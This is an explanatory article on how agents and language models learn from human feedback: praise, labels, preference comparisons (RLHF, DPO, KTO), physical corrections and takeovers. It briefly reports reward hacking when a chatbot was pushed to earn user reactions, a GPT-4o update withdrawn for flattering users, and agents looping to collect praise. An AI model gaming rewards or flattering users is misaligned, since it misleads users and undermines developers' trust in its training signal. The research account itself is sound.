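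Bowling suits this method well because anyone can see how many pins fell. The assumed delay matters here because teachers tended to wait for the result before judging, typically responding 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that decided it. Spreading credit evenly over delays of up to 4 seconds worked better than a distribution that favoured more recent actions.

### Treating "good" as a label for the right action

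Another interpretation of "good" is that the agent chose the correct action. Griffith and colleagues developed a method called Advise on this basis, and named the general approach *policy shaping*. It assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

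With C at 0.8, one "right" gives an action an 80% probability of being right, two give it 94%, and two "rights" with one "wrong" give it 80% again. Further praise raises this probability but not the action's value, so the agent gains nothing by pacing.

Advise also lets the agent learn from the task's reward. The agent estimates from experience how likely each action is to be the best, multiplies this by the probability from the teacher's labels, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the robot's own trials give the route across the rug a 60% chance of being best and the detour 40%, and the owner has labelled the detour "right" once. If only one route can be right, the label gives the detour an 80% chance, and the robot takes it with a combined probability of 73%. More experience can still overturn a mistaken label.

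In the experiments, Advise clearly outperformed adding feedback to the reward when the simulated teacher labelled every action correctly. When the teacher labelled only a tenth of the actions in Pac-Man, Advise did about as well as learning with no teacher, and adding feedback to the reward did much worse. When the teacher labelled half the actions and 80% of those labels were correct, adding feedback to the reward did slightly better in Pac-Man and Advise did better in Frogger. Advise kept its advantage in a larger Frogger game with 33,360 situations, where the competing methods no longer helped.

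No people took part, and the teacher made errors at random, which people may not do. The program also needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8 and the program assumed 0.55, it hardly used the labels. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but the program then treats even a single mistaken label as certain, which can lead to a poor policy when labels are rare.

### Whether judgments change as the agent improves

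TAMER and Advise both pool early and late judgments as though the teacher had applied one standard throughout. Knox and Stone suspected that teachers raise their standards as an agent improves, but did not test this. Earlier researchers had seen teachers give less feedback over time, but fatigue could also explain this.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers watched the dog complete the task three times and rated each move from −50 to 50. In the first two attempts, one group saw a "bad" dog walk through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog avoid them by an unnecessarily long route, and a third saw a "good" dog take the best route. In the third attempt, every group saw the dog take that same long route.

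| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the first move in the third attempt | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised the same move that the other two groups criticized. Fatigue can't explain this difference, because everyone had rated the same number of attempts. But the experiment covered only three attempts, and participants were told at the start how good their dog was, so it provides little evidence about how standards shift over hours of teaching.

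MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. In the rug example, a robot that takes the detour half the time should receive praise of 1.87 for choosing it. The advantage falls to 0.37 when the robot takes the detour nine times in ten, and to zero when it always does. If a third route clips the corner of the rug and returns 4, a robot that usually drives straight across, which returns 2.16, should be praised for taking it, while one that usually goes round, which returns 5.90, should be criticised. The dog experiment supports this only in part. When an alright dog repeats its usual route, the advantage is zero, yet people scolded it, so they must also have been comparing its route with the best one.

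Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback directly to change the policy:

θ ← θ + αf · ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, f is the feedback, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. Praise raises the probability of the action in proportion to f, criticism lowers it, and silence leaves it unchanged. When the feedback equals the advantage, this is a standard policy-gradient update, except that the person supplies the advantage instead of the program estimating it.

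One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. The robot acted every 33 milliseconds, and the program applied each judgment to what the robot had been doing 0.2 seconds earlier, with less credit for older actions. With a +1 or −1, actions a second older got about a fifth of the credit. With a +4, even actions a minute older got almost full credit, so the trainer could reward a long sequence. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then pressed +4. The robot then went to the cylinder by itself.

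TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that built on earlier lessons, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one test the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, so the model learned to predict a large reward. A later, single reward was smaller than predicted, so the model lowered its prediction and the robot drove off. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

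This comparison involved one expert trainer who knew which teaching strategies COACH was meant to support. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH could behave suboptimally whether the feedback expressed a reward, a verdict on the policy or an advantage. They proved that a modified version converges with each. The right delay depends on the task and the trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a neural-network version for the video game Minecraft, where a delay of just over a second worked well, compared with the 0.2 seconds that MacGlashan and colleagues had used for their robot.

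### A study with 50 teachers

Most of these experiments used very few teachers, and some used only the researchers. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or tasks. Participants rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a scale instead of pressing keys. They did this for 10 minutes per task while a second neural network learned to predict their ratings. That network then supplied the ratings for another 10 minutes of training.

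The tasks were a modified bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze and a game of hide-and-seek. In bowling, the human ratings made little difference. In the other two games, agents trained with GUIDE achieved success rates up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm without a teacher, and matched its final success rate in half the time. Averaged over all 50 teachers, GUIDE also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. But that comparison favours GUIDE, because its agents learned from both the task's reward and the person's feedback, while the Deep TAMER agents learned only from the feedback.

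GUIDE adds the ratings to the task reward, the same use of praise that led the robot to pace. In the two maze games, there is little risk that the agent will wander to collect praise, because it loses 1 point per step and ratings run from −1 to +1. Even constant praise can only cancel that penalty, while success earns 10 points. The risk would be greater in a task without such a penalty.

Before teaching, the participants took six short tests of abilities such as reaction time and mentally rotating objects. The 15 with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole, and the two tests that involved fitting or rotating shapes best predicted success. Teachers also differ in style. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 survey describes research in which some people mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, some mostly punished mistakes, and some said very little. Silence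 from a teacher who only punishes suggests that the action was correct, while silence from one who only rewards suggests that it was a mistake. In another experiment, researchers changed what silence meant by giving teachers different instructions, and the agents had to interpret it accordingly to learn well.

### Ratings and thumbs for language models

Language-model developers also collect praise and criticism, usually for a whole answer, which a person may rate on a scale or with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If the program treats the conversation so far as the state and the answer as a single action, it has only one judgment to maximise and can't collect a series of small rewards by pacing. Developers can therefore train a reward model to predict the rating, much as TAMER predicts praise, and use the prediction as the reward. However, people use the scale differently. One person's 4 out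 of 5 may mean the same as another's 3, and a model trained on both will treat the gap as a difference in the quality of the answers.

A thumb is simpler, but popular training methods need a preference comparison between two answers to the same question, and a chatbot's users normally see only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed *KTO* (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) to learn from unpaired labels. It starts with a frozen copy of the model, the reference. For each labelled answer, the program computes r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become under the model in training than under the reference. It also estimates z, the average of r over the model's own answers. Training then tries to increase

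σ(k(r − z)) for a liked answer, and σ(k(z − r)) for a disliked one

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and k sets how sharply the score responds. Suppose k is 1 and z is 0. A liked answer scores 0.5 at the start, 0.67 when it has become twice as likely and 0.8 when it has become four times as likely. The gains shrink, so the program doesn't push one answer up without limit. The shape borrows from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Developers can also give liked and disliked answers different weights if one kind is much more common.

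Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or exceeded methods trained on pairs of answers, using models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could do so with up to 90% fewer liked examples. They made most of their labels by splitting existing comparisons, marking the preferred answer as liked and the other as disliked. This is a fair test of whether the algorithm needs pairs, but weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users, who choose when to click and may mean different things by it.

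Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such clicks in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's users would give an answer a "love" reaction, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the resulting model received 28% more love reactions. This does not establish that its answers were better, because the researchers had trained it to earn those reactions. They also found that pushing harder for reactions led to reward hacking. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and had been trained partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

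## What does an agent learn from choices between two behaviours?

Two people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer deserves a 3 or a 4 and still agree that it is better than another answer. The household robot's owner may struggle to score a crossing but easily pick the better of two. Each comparison carries little information, though, because it shows which option is better but not by how much. To turn thousands of choices into a reward function, a program needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption has worked well for training agents, although it is a rather poor description of how people choose.

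### Learning a reward from short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents for tasks such as scrambling an egg, where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it or write a reward for it. In their method, people give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience, and a reward model fitted to that feedback scores the rest.

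The agent first acts at random. The program cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says they can't tell, in which case the program discards the pair. A neural network learns a reward from the answers, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise it. The person keeps comparing new clips as the agent improves, but the program asks less often over time.

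The network assigns a reward to every moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 beats 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in KTO. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. T-REX later applied the same formula to ranked demonstrations. Only the gap between the totals matters. A gap of 1 predicts that people choose the better clip 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Elo ratings predict the results of chess games from rating differences in a similar way.

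Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which adds up over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ log P(the clip that the person chose)

Suppose the network's predicted totals for two clips differ by 2. If the person chooses the clip with the higher total, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If they choose the other clip, it adds 2.13. An unexpected choice therefore pushes the totals together much harder than an expected one pushes them apart. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, so it also pushes the totals together.

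People sometimes press the wrong key, however large the difference between the clips. Under the plain formula, one such mistake on a pair with a gap of 10 would add 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then never exceeds 95%, and one mistake adds at most 3.

To decide which pairs to show people, they trained three reward networks on different random samples of the comparisons. For each pair they needed, they drew ten candidate pairs and favoured those on which the networks disagreed most. If the networks give a clip a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being preferred, a person's answer will correct at least one of them. If all three give it 90%, the answer will probably change them little. Disagreement was a crude guide, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

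### Where the learned reward did better or worse

The experiments used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games with known rewards, which the researchers hid from the agent. They also blacked out the game scores and kept attempts from ending early, since a robot could otherwise learn that falling over is bad because it ends the attempt. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two clips. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same method with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

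On the robot tasks, 700 of the program's choices produced agents nearly as good as those trained directly on the true reward. With 1,400 choices, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before high reward. On most tasks, human choices were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's. They were more useful than the program's on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for standing upright, but this helped less.

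Atari games were harder. With 3,300 of the program's choices, agents matched or nearly matched training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. They reached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Q*bert, and did not reach it in Space Invaders and Breakout. People gave 5,500 comparisons per game, and these usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained by people failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained by people beat the one trained on the true reward. An agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

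The method also taught behaviour for which no reward existed. In under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons to do repeated backflips and land upright. A two-legged runner learned from another 800 to move forward on one leg. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged success by watching the robots.

The timing of the comparisons mattered a great deal. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model was trained only on the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting comparisons during training lets people penalise such habits as they appear.

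Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, even when a program supplied exact scores, because the size of the rewards varied so much. Neither was consistently better on Atari games. The agent learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per second of video. The researchers used the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their time working out what was going on. The labour for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

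### From clips to written answers

A language model can produce fluent text before anyone compares its answers, so people's choices only have to steer it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which often failed to follow instructions. The resulting InstructGPT models are long obsolete, but they established the best-known form of the procedure.

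OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers from a training set of about 13,000 prompts. This step is cloning, and it means the later stages start with a model that at least attempts the task. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise choices. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then trained the language model to write answers with high predicted reward. This stage used 31,000 prompts and needed no new human labels.

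Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Both models had 175 billion parameters, but the contractors also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The InstructGPT models showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, and they got worse at some standard tests of reading and translation until the researchers mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training.

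Most of the contractors who judged the results had also supplied training data, which could have inflated the win rates. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with new contractors, who preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did.

### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

The reward model has learned only from answers that people compared, which the starting model mostly wrote. Its scores for very different text may be worthless, and an agent that maximises them can end up with answers nobody likes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise

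E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, r the learned reward, π the model in training and π_ref the frozen starting model. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much the two models differ. KTO estimates it as z, the average log-ratio over the model's own answers. λ, which Rafailov and colleagues write as β, sets how strongly the model is penalised for drifting from the starting model. The penalty also preserves variety, since the model would otherwise tend to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

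This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose a clear answer earns a reward of 2 and a rambling one earns 1, and the starting model gives the clear answer 20% of the time and the rambling one 80% of the time. If λ is 1, the best policy gives the clear answer 40% of the time, which leaves a reward of about 1.3 after the penalty. Giving it every time would earn more reward but incur a penalty of 1.61, leaving about 0.4. If λ is 10, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is so large that the best policy gives the clear answer only 22% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it gives the clear answer almost always.

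Anyone can work this out by hand for two possible answers, but a real model can write far too many answers to compute Z(x), which is a sum over all of them. Developers therefore used PPO to approach the solution by trial and error, which requires several large networks and a constant supply of newly written answers.

### Training on the choices directly

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both Z(x) and the separate reward model, which they called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). They took the logarithm of the exact solution and rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the policy:

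r(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. If y₁ is the answer the person chose and y₂ the one they rejected, the predicted probability of their choice is

σ(λ log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − λ log[π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)])

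DPO adjusts the language model to maximise the logarithm of this probability over all the comparisons. The formula uses only probabilities that the two language models can compute for existing answers, so training needs neither new answers nor reinforcement learning.

In the earlier example, with λ at 1, the probability of the clear answer rose from 20% to 40%, a change of 0.70 in its logarithm. The probability of the rambling answer fell from 80% to 60%, a change of −0.30 in its logarithm. The difference between these changes is 1, exactly the gap between the two answers' rewards. The trained policy and the starting model together therefore contain the reward model that DPO leaves out.

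Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Each comparison has a weight, which makes the step larger the more wrong the model is about that comparison. Every weight starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.12 when the implied reward for the chosen answer is 2 higher than for the rejected one, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without these weights could make the language model degenerate.

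On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, and did as well or better at summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. However, basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The Pong agents trained on early comparisons suggest this is risky, because as the language model improves, it writes answers unlike any that people have judged. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the compared answers as π_ref. If that model isn't available, they first train a substitute on the preferred answers.

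### What people compare

The Bradley–Terry formula needs a total for each option but doesn't specify what that total should measure. Christiano and colleagues used the sum of the rewards within each clip, called the *partial return*. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people more often judge how far behaviour falls short of the best available, a shortfall they call *regret*.

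Suppose the household robot gets a reward of −1 for every move and the door is five moves away. One clip shows two moves towards the door, and the other shows two moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that the owner will choose each clip half the time, although most people would pick the one where the robot moves towards the door.

When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

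regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

where V* is the return that the best policy would earn from a state onwards. The robot that moves towards the door starts at −5, spends 2 and ends at −3, so its regret is 0. The one that moves away ends at −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the owner picks the better clip 98% of the time.

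When chance affects the result, Knox and colleagues define a decision's regret as the expected return it gave up, which leaves out luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but the regret is still positive because buying the ticket was a poor decision. Regret is the negative of the advantage from the COACH experiments, except that it is measured against the best policy instead of the agent's current one.

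Whether people judge clips by partial return or by regret affects what a program can learn from their choices, even with unlimited data. Suppose a gamble ends half the time in a loss of 10 and half the time in a win, and the safe option pays 0. The gamble is worth taking if the win pays 11 but not if it pays 9. In both cases, people who always choose the clip with the higher partial return will prefer winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, so a program can't tell from their choices whether to gamble. It helps if they occasionally choose the clip with the lower partial return, because the frequency of those choices shows how large the differences in return are. People who judge by regret choose the gamble only when it is the better decision, so a program can learn directly from their choices whether to take it.

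Even when people's choices are noisy, their choices between equally long clips can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step. Adding 2 to each step's reward raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so every predicted choice stays the same. But a robot that lost 1 per move now gains 1 per move, so its best policy is to stay away from the door for ever. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often make every attempt last equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did.

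To find out which model describes people better, researchers taught online workers a delivery game. A van on a grid earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller costs and gains for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants. Random guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.69 per choice, where lower is better. The partial-return model achieved 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave the participants' actual choices typical probabilities of roughly 54% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The regret model predicts people's choices better, but it still leaves much of their behaviour unexplained.

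Both models worked well with large sets of choices, but with small sets, the regret model more often produced reward functions that led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the choices specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those choices, it led to worse driving than acting at random.

The regret model assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues designed the game to make this difficult. Bad driving was easy to spot, but the best route was hard to work out from most positions. The regret model still predicted choices better. However, the researchers had taught participants the reward function, which is impossible in a task where nobody knows it. Instructions also matter. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the events in the clip and ignore how the agent had got there. Contractors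 who did so may have relied more on partial returns than Knox's participants did.

### Why the wrong assumption can still work

If people choose by regret, a program that assumes they choose by partial return should fail to learn the true rewards. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found that the program instead learns numbers that approximate each action's advantage relative to the best policy, which is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every other action. If the program learns these numbers exactly, an agent that treats them as rewards still finds the best policy, and it learns faster because each number already accounts for later consequences.

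Small errors can break this result. If the learned numbers around some loop add up to slightly more than zero, the agent can circle for ever instead of finishing the task, like the robot that paced for praise. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will try to finish even when it should keep going. In 1,080 simulated training runs, treating the advantage as a reward changed the agent's performance in 75, and the loop rule correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those. Adding clips that continue with zero reward after the task has ended reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

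This also offers a different explanation of how chatbots learn. An early answer can affect the rest of the conversation, yet developers usually train the model to maximise the reward of its next answer alone. If that reward measures only immediate quality, training does not account for these later effects. But if annotators choose the answer that is the best decision at that point, the fitted reward is an advantage, and maximising it one answer at a time is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations, but the second depends on annotators foreseeing where an answer will lead, which they may find hard.

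### Teaching people to fit the model

Researchers can also change how people choose instead of changing the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They displayed each path's partial return or regret, trained people to calculate it, or reworded the question. They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

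| Change | Intended model | Participants (changed / control) | Choices fitted the model better? | Learned reward improved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the figure | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Train people, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
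| Train people, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the figure requires a known reward function, so that experiment shows only that people can be influenced. Training and rewording would work in practice, although the groups were small and the researchers assessed the last column by comparing performance curves. In the original game, training people to use partial return moved their choices in the intended direction but produced a worse reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. So getting people to match an algorithm's assumption doesn't help if their answers then omit what the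 algorithm needs.

Regret was harder to teach. People who learned to calculate it and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating. The control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question worded to encourage a third way of choosing moved people significantly towards regret instead.

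### Comparisons in 2026

The best-known use of comparisons is still training language models. An annotator reads a prompt and picks the best of two or more answers, and developers either fit a reward model to the choices or train on them directly with DPO or one of its variants. In a revised version of their study, which cites work from 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that most of these comparisons are still between single answers, where the distinction between partial return and regret makes little difference. They know of no widespread use of comparisons between whole multi-turn conversations. The distinction will matter more if developers start asking people to compare long attempts by language-model agents, in which a sound early decision can lead to a bad result.

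Comparisons are also common in research on robots. Researchers have combined them with demonstrations to train agents on Atari games. Comparisons are most useful when quality is easy to recognise but hard to define, as with a summary, the tone of a reply or a backflip. They are less necessary when the reward can be verified, as when a program must pass a fixed set of tests. Developers now use AI systems to make many of the comparisons that people once made.

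The revised study also cites evidence that annotators interpret instructions such as "choose the more helpful answer" differently, and that some change their answers when they know they are training a system. It therefore treats collecting preferences as a form of survey design, where the wording of the question affects the reward the agent learns.

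## What does an agent learn from corrections, stops, words and unintended signals?

People give comparisons when they sit down to answer questions, but an owner who sees the household robot heading for the rug is more likely to push it aside, press the stop button or shout. The robot can learn from each of these reactions only if its program includes some account of why the person reacted. A push might be an accident, a request to move over a few centimetres, or a sign that the robot has the wrong goal.

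### Pushing a robot arm

Robot arms that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. Under *impedance control*, the most common approach, the arm behaves as if a spring held it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes and returns to the path when they let go. If the arm is carrying coffee over a laptop, someone has to keep pushing to hold it away. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) that people often push a robot on purpose, because its plan is wrong. In their method, a push changes the reward function, and the arm uses the new one to replan its path.

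The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how close the cup stays to the table. The program first estimates the route the person wants by bending the planned route in the direction of the push while keeping both ends fixed. It then compares the two routes and updates the weights:

θ ← θ + α[Φ(bent route) − Φ(planned route)]

Here θ is the vector of feature weights, Φ is the total of each feature along a route, and α is the step size. Suppose closeness to the table totals 0.2 on the planned route and 0.6 on the bent one. With α at 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2. The push changes the reward as well as the path, so pushing the arm down towards one table also makes it travel lower over the next.

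People can't push a jointed arm precisely. If the same push also brings the cup closer to the person's body, raising that feature from 0.1 to 0.3, the program wrongly learns that the person wants hot coffee close to them. Losey and colleagues therefore update only the feature that changed most. They tested this with a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards themselves. This person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated one. The two versions did equally well when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

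Ten people then corrected a real seven-jointed arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high above a table or over a laptop. They spent less time and effort pushing when the arm learned from them than when it used impedance control. The researchers had chosen the goals and shown participants the right behaviour, so the study tests whether pushes can convey a known goal, not how well they convey preferences that people have never had to put into words. The researchers also had to give the robot the relevant features in advance. Without a feature for laptops, it can't learn from pushes to avoid them in general.

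One push often corrects a problem caused by an earlier one. For example, someone may pull the cup down, find it too close to their chest and then push it away. *Physical Interaction as Communication* treats such pushes as independent evidence, whereas *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a method that accounts for how they are related.

### What a stop or takeover tells the agent

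When someone presses an emergency stop, the robot learns that something it was doing, or was about to do, was bad, but not what it should have done instead. A takeover shows it that as well, because the person steers the robot out of trouble before handing back control. The robot can also learn from the time between takeovers. Suppose it makes a mistake on 20% of its moves, and its supervisor catches 80% of those mistakes and never intervenes needlessly. A move the supervisor lets pass then has only about a 5% chance of being a mistake, compared with 20% when nobody is watching.

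Bıyık argues in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (2025) that subtracting a point whenever a person intervenes ignores how the person corrected the robot and what they were trying to achieve. This uniform penalty can also teach the household robot never to move, if reaching the door earns no reward.

Rewarding the person's actions during a takeover is no better. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) considered giving +1 for each of these actions. The agent can then earn points by driving badly, since bad driving makes the person take control. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned nothing useful, however much the person helped.

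Their own method, proxy value propagation, attaches the numbers to action values instead. During a takeover, the program records both the person's action and the action the agent would have taken in the same situation. It trains the value of the first towards +1 and the value of the second towards −1:

loss = [Q(s, person's action) − 1]² + [Q(s, agent's action) + 1]²

The agent now compares two actions in one situation, and the one that provoked the takeover has the lower value. A second part of the loss spreads these values to situations where nobody intervened. It moves the value of each action toward γ times the best value available in the next situation. This is the usual rule of value learning without the reward. When the second part was removed, the success rate in a driving simulator fell from 86% to 22%.

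In that experiment, a person supervised a simulated car with a keyboard, and the researchers tested the trained policy on roads not used in training.

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Total steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value propagation | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% |
| Copying with extra weight on takeovers | 35,800 | 45,000 | 47% |
| Copying the takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 39,000 | 51,000 | 5% |
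| Ordinary cloning | 30,000 | 30,000 | 7% |
| Best reinforcement learning on the simulator's reward | 0 | 1,000,000 | 82% |

HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take control. Peng and colleagues' method needed about an hour of supervised driving to reach a similar level when the person used a gamepad. Training involved about 77 crashes, compared with at least 1,700 for the standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. In a second simulator, half an hour of training produced a 73% success rate, compared with 60% for the best rival that used takeovers. The exact gaps are uncertain because the researchers could repeat the rival methods with human supervisors only a few times, and they reported the best version of each policy saved during training. The method also relies on an attentive supervisor who drives well, and poor human driving damaged the learning.

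### Combining takeovers with practice

An agent trained only on takeovers has no independent measure of success. For a task such as inserting a memory card into a computer, a program can check the result and reward the robot, so the robot can learn from that reward while a person takes over to get it out of bad situations. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, HIL-SERL.

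A person operates the robot to produce about 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of failure, which are used to train a classifier that gives a reward only when the task is complete. The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. While the robot practices, the person watches and takes over with a hand-held controller when it gets stuck or is about to do damage. The program keeps one store of demonstrations and another of the robot's own experience. It adds the takeovers to both and draws half of each training batch from each store. This gives the corrections extra weight, but the robot can still find a better solution than the person's.

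Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real robot, including pauses and computing time, but fitting a flexible timing belt took 6 hours. The final policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each task, while imitation policies had an average success rate of 49.7%. On most tasks, the imitation policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of takeovers. The policies trained by reinforcement learning were also faster, finishing in 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 for imitation. Discounting makes earlier success worth more, so reinforcement learning encourages speed in a way that imitation does not.

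To test how much the takeovers helped, Luo and colleagues removed them and raised the number of demonstrations to 200. Success fell to 48% at inserting the memory card and to zero at assembling a car dashboard. Success at a third task, flipping an object in a pan, was still 100%. People can hardly take over in the middle of a flip, and the robot can apparently learn this movement by trial and error. Takeovers therefore seem most useful when a robot must keep adjusting its movements and rarely reaches a reward without help.

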